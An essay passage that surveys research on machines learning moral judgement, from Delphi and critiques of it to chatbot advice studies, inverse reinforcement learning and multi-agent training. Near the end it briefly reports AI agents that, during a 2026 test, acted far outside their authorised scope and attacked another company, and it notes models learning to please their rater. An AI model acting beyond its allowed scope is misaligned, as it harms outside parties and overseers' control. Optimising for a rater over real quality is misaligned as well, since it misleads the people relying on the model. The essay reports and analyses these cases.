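Delphi also responded sensibly to many changes in a case. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong. It called driving a friend to the airport in the morning "considerate", but doing so without bringing a licence "irresponsible". This is close to the problem of the borrowed car, although one of the 1.7 million examples may have mentioned licences. The researchers wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test this ability. When an added detail changed people's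 judgement, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, but by the right amount in only 74.5 per cent of cases.

Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the sort of question it could get wrong. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry. Perhaps a respectable-sounding purpose sometimes changed its verdict, even if the purpose could not justify the act. According to Carnegie Council, visitors to the website also found that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on your children's Christmas presents, and they easily got it to give racist and sexist verdicts. Within days the institute added a disclaimer.

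Other mistakes came from the people whose judgements Delphi had learned. It classed eating with your left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The researchers also tested it on about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Its answers denied the right in 1.3 per cent of them, most often when the statement was about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the denials may therefore have meant that poor people lack these rights in practice, not that they ought to lack them.

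Jiang and colleagues tried to correct Delphi by combining it with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Another program then found the verdict that best fitted both the rules and Delphi's own answers. This improved accuracy by 3.7 per cent on questions designed to trip Delphi up, but reduced it by 2 per cent on ordinary ones. The improvement on questions about genocide seems worth having, though McDowell would not have been surprised that rules could make ordinary judgement slightly worse.

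### The weight of an ox

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to training machines to make moral judgements at all, however accurate the machines might become. They recall a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the truth. Anyone can check such a guess by weighing the ox, but Talat and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the average moral opinion as the right one in the same way. In parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a program trained on their verdicts could learn the same prejudice.

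They also argue that Delphi's verdicts instruct people as well as describe what people think. Answering "can I do this?" with "it's wrong" is an instruction, whatever the program's makers intended. Some of its verdicts were not about ethics. Delphi labelled it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is good advice, but ignoring it doesn't wrong anyone.

Jiang and colleagues answer much of this in a later paper. They present Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of particular American participants. They say they don't necessarily endorse those judgements, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They take their method from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could collect people's judgements about many cases and look for the principles behind them. Rawls later added that principles should sometimes correct the judgements. Jiang and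 colleagues accept that Delphi by itself does only the first part. Their experiment with Gert's rules was a first attempt at using principles to correct judgements.

This is a fair defence of Delphi as a description of opinion, but it weakens the case that Delphi had learned to judge. An outsider can predict what Episcopalians will say about hats without having any view about hats. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes the same point about arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, and we wouldn't call it good at mathematics. The 7 per cent of cases in which Delphi and the participants disagreed are also hard to interpret, since Delphi may have had the better answer in some of them.

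Talat and colleagues say that societies improve their ethics by arguing, as they did over slavery, and that a program trained on existing opinions leaves no room for argument. This is a stronger objection to averaging opinions than to learning from records. A library can hold the writings of both abolitionists and their opponents, and a reader can side with the minority. Delphi had little basis for doing so because its training data left out most of the argument. Many of the situations in that data came from an online forum where strangers debate who was at fault in a quarrel, but the researchers trained Delphi on brief descriptions and verdicts.

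Their point about accountability is harder to answer. If Delphi gives a terrible verdict, the people who supplied the examples can't be expected to answer for it, because they never saw the question and had no say in how anyone would use their work. Delphi can't answer for it either. You could complain to the Allen Institute, but then you would be holding the institute accountable, as you would a carmaker for faulty brakes.

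### Advice from chatbots

The language models behind today's chatbots first learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, which is roughly what Railton proposed machines should do with human behaviour. Developers then usually train the models further with *human feedback*. In a common version, people choose the better of two answers, a second program learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the model until the second program scores its answers highly.

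Several studies have compared these machines' moral advice with people's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults explanations of why various acts were wrong or acceptable, without revealing that some were by GPT-4 and the others by university students. The adults rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the difference to GPT-4's writing style. Students answering a researcher's questions also have little reason to polish their writing.

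Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such results with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

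Some of those columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the dates overlap. They avoided the problem in their own study by using GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less.

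In late 2023 they asked business students, members of the public, and a panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics to judge the two sets of advice without knowing the source. Ratings of usefulness didn't differ detectably between the two sets. When people had to choose between two answers to the same dilemma, they chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose GPT-4's 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to show which answers experts prefer.

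A second experiment tested whether 642 people would want such advice. Before seeing any, they preferred a human expert in 72.6 per cent of cases. That fell to 53.2 per cent among people who read both answers with the sources labelled, and to 46.3 per cent among those who read them unlabelled. Something close to Howell's imaginary app for moral questions now exists, and people seem to mind it less once they have read its answers.

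These results are impressive for a learner that has never had a friend, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. But readers may find advice useful because it is agreeable, and Appiah sometimes has to tell his readers things they won't like. Human feedback trains models to produce answers that people prefer, so a test of which answer people prefer measures something close to what the developers were trying to increase.

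The short cases in most such tests also leave out one of the hardest parts of moral judgement, noticing which facts matter. *Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments that compared language models with ordinary people and with philosophers. On standard cases, where nearly every detail is morally relevant, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several of the models did worse than the ordinary people.

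### New cases and new wording

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, doubt that models apply moral lessons to cases unlike those they learned from. They trained a small language model called BERT to recognise which kind of moral concern a situation involves. In their data, "kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "not telling my mom I smoke weed" both come under authority, although they have hardly anything else in common. BERT did much better on the cases it had trained on than on new ones, and it barely improved when the researchers increased the number of training cases from 1,000 to as many as 210,000. More examples did bring it close to perfect on a comparison task, which was to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative.

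Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to get a new moral case right only if it has learned from one with similar wording. If the archivist learned as BERT does, she would tend to misjudge cases worded unlike any in her records. But BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. The task was also odd, since many thoughtful people would say that the trouble with throwing a child out of his own birthday party is that it is unkind.

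More capable models can still change their verdicts when the wording changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they studied, unlike people, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. Such a model might say no both when someone asks whether to lend a car and when they ask whether to refuse. Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg also found in 2025 that changing a dilemma's wording could alter how closely a model's answers matched people's.

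A single test is hard to interpret when a model's answers depend on wording. If a model answers one version of the question about the car correctly, we need to ask it in several other ways before concluding that it has understood about the licence. This dependence on wording doesn't show that models have no moral outlook, because a villager's answers can depend on wording too.

Models don't simply reproduce average opinion, either. In the Moral Machine, an online game, people from many countries chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* put similar choices to dozens of models. When most models in the GPT-4o family chose, obeying the law raised a character's chance of being spared by about 80 percentage points, compared with 40 when people chose. Being a human rather than a pet raised it by 90 points, compared with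 60. Being young raised it less than when people chose. The models differed from people even though the human results had been public for years and may have been in the training data.

Machines do seem to pick up at least one human habit, the special reluctance to approve of pushing the man in Footbridge. *A moral Turing test* found the same pattern in two older OpenAI models. The models may just have learned the usual verdicts, since trolley problems and people's answers to them are all over the internet. Still, a learner can evidently acquire the pattern by reading, though perhaps not the feeling that goes with it in people.

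### Learning generosity from a cooking game

All these systems learned from words. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether a program could learn a value from what people did. They had 300 Americans play a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in neighbouring kitchens make onion soup. One cook had onions close to the stove, and the other had to walk a long way for them. The first cook could help by leaving an onion on a shared counter, but this left less time to make soup. Each person played the cook with the nearby onions for 60 seconds, while a computer-controlled neighbour kept signalling for help.

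The researchers recruited 190 people who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino, because earlier studies had suggested that Latinos in America tend to put more emphasis on the group's welfare. In the first round, the Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they made, and the white players 0.14. The differences between players in the same group were far larger than the difference between the two averages. People also learned from how the computer treated them. After a round in which they were the unlucky cook and the computer helped them, they gave away about twice as many onions as before.

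The program estimated how much reward each group got from features of the game, such as having an onion in their own pot or seeing the neighbour hold one. Oliveira and colleagues then divided the average reward for a sequence of moves that shared an onion by the average reward for a sequence that made soup. This ratio was higher for the program trained on Latino players, and both groups' ratios fell between those of a program trained on purely selfish play and one trained on constant sharing. The program trained on Latino players also had the higher ratio of the two groups in six new kitchens, without further training.

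The researchers also tried the learned rewards on a different problem, in which a computer agent with a good income could give money to a poorer one. The agent using rewards learned from Latino players gave more often. But it could apply those rewards to money only because the researchers had set it up to treat money like onions. Nobody checked whether the people who shared more onions would also have given more money.

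Inferring values from choices always requires assumptions about how people choose, and the ones made here are easy to doubt. A player who ignored the signal may not have cared about his neighbour, or he may have been concentrating on his soup and missed it. Players also lost no money by sharing. And the researchers had put "other agent has onion" on the program's list of features, so it didn't have to learn that other people's onions might matter.

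The archivist might not act on people's values after inferring them, but the program did, because the researchers programmed it to pursue the rewards it had inferred. This gave it something like motivation, but watching generous people hadn't made it care. If the researchers had reversed the sign of the rewards, the program would have learned just as much about people but acted on the opposite values.

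### Simulated neighbours and moral rewards

Other researchers have tried to give machines something like a social life. In 2023, Ruibo Liu and colleagues built a simulated society of language models. One model drafted an answer to a difficult question, neighbouring models criticised and rated the draft, and the first model wrote an improved version. The researchers then trained another model on the drafts, criticisms and revisions. They reported that this model did better on tests of whether its answers were helpful and harmless, including when someone tried to trick it.

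They described this as learning from social interaction, but the final model, like the archivist, learned from a record, which in its case was of other models' interactions. The record was unusually good because it included the models' mistakes, what other models said about them, and second attempts. The neighbouring models also had nothing at stake, and whatever they knew about ethics came from human writing.

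A 2024 follow-up study by Ruiyi Wang and colleagues used conversations in which each model had a goal, such as persuading a friend to share a blanket. They trained a small model on the conversations that another model rated highest. By that model's ratings, the small model became about as good at reaching its goals as a much larger one, but human judges rated it less highly. A learner that interacts with only one kind of partner may learn to please that partner.

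Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues took a different approach in 2024, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players, Ann and Ben, decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever Ben does, Ann gets more points in that round by not cooperating, but both get more if they both cooperate than if neither does.

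The researchers had a small language model play the game repeatedly and varied what it was rewarded for. One version rewarded it for the total the two players received. Under this rule, if Ben cooperates, Ann earns 6 by cooperating instead of 4, and if he doesn't, she earns 4 instead of 2, so cooperating is always better. Another version penalised the model for failing to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated. Models trained in these ways could give up a selfish strategy they had learned earlier, and some of what they learned carried over to other simple games.

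This is participation in a fairly strict sense, because each player's moves affected the other's. But the judgement that exploiting people is wrong came from Tennant and colleagues, who wrote it into the rewards in advance, and not from the partner. A partner who stops cooperating after you cheat him gives you a reason to behave, but even Holmes's bad man, who cares only about the consequences for himself, could appreciate that reason. The experiment shows that interaction can be a good way to practise a value that someone else has supplied.

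### Stated choices and conduct

Language models readily state moral choices when asked, and researchers have found that these statements follow a pattern. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 short questions about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts someone in hospital, and the culprit could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Some questions asked whether it was right to report the crime, some whether people do report it, and some whether the model itself would.

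The models nearly always answered that reporting the crime was right, but they predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves stayed close to their answers about what was right. In one example, a model first answered that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to report a burglary by a best friend, then predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

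So models trained on human writing can separate what people approve of from what they do, which Delphi failed to do with the rights of the poor. An archivist needs this distinction because the choices in her files will often differ from the verdicts. The accuracy of the predictions is less clear. The researchers compared some of them with the answers of four people, but describe these people as deciding whether each case *should* be reported, not whether anybody would report it.

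The paper suggests that models may give too little weight to loyalty, which matters more in some cultures than in others. That may be true, although the duty to report a friend who has put somebody in hospital isn't only a Western idea. The answers about what the model would do are even harder to interpret, because the case was hypothetical and the model had no friend to lose. Most people would also say they were readier to report their brother than they would turn out to be.

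The behaviour of systems that can act is better evidence, and it has been less reassuring. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted far outside their authorised scope and attacked another company. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described the incident in August, as did a separate investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The reports cover particular systems in an unusual situation, and don't show how often agents behave like this. But models had been condemning burglary in questionnaires for years, and these agents could very likely have said that the attack was wrong. People can also do what they judge to be wrong, as some ethicists do when they eat meat. This may be easier to explain in machines, because developers often train agents on whether they complete a task. An agent can then learn to give good moral answers in one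 part of its training and to finish the task by any means in another.

### Whose experience is in the text

A chatbot's moral advice is good evidence about what someone could learn by reading, but the texts it learned from are full of other people's social experience. The people who wrote them had broken promises, forgiven relatives and lost their tempers before they wrote about such things. In Heyes's terms, the model learned *from* these people, even though none of them knew it.

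Models learn moral judgement from text written by people who dealt with each other, and no comparable body of text exists by people who never did. Researchers could remove explicit moral discussion from the training text and test what a model could still judge, but the remaining text would still record moral reactions, such as the shame of characters in novels. These models can therefore show that a learner doesn't need a social past of its own to give competent moral verdicts, but not that such verdicts could exist if nobody had a social past.

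Human feedback complicates even the first of these conclusions because, unlike an archive, it responds to the learner's own answers. If a model gives callous advice and people keep choosing the kinder alternative, it will become less likely to give such advice. This is a kind of social response, but a very limited one, because the person choosing may never have needed the advice, usually doesn't explain the choice to the model, and won't be there next week to see whether anything has changed. The villager, by contrast, could argue with his brother, who reproached him for a week.

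Delphi is a better test of whether ethics can be learned from records than the newer chatbots are, although they give much better advice. Its makers trained it on text and recorded verdicts, and did not adjust it using people's preferences among its answers. It still learned to distinguish a considerate lift to the airport from an irresponsible one.

Developers trained the newer models on people's responses to them, but also gave them far more text and computing power, so the responses may not explain why these models judge better. The later training may even have made them worse in at least one respect. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models before and after their makers turned them into chatbots, and concluded that the tendency to answer "no" probably came from that stage.
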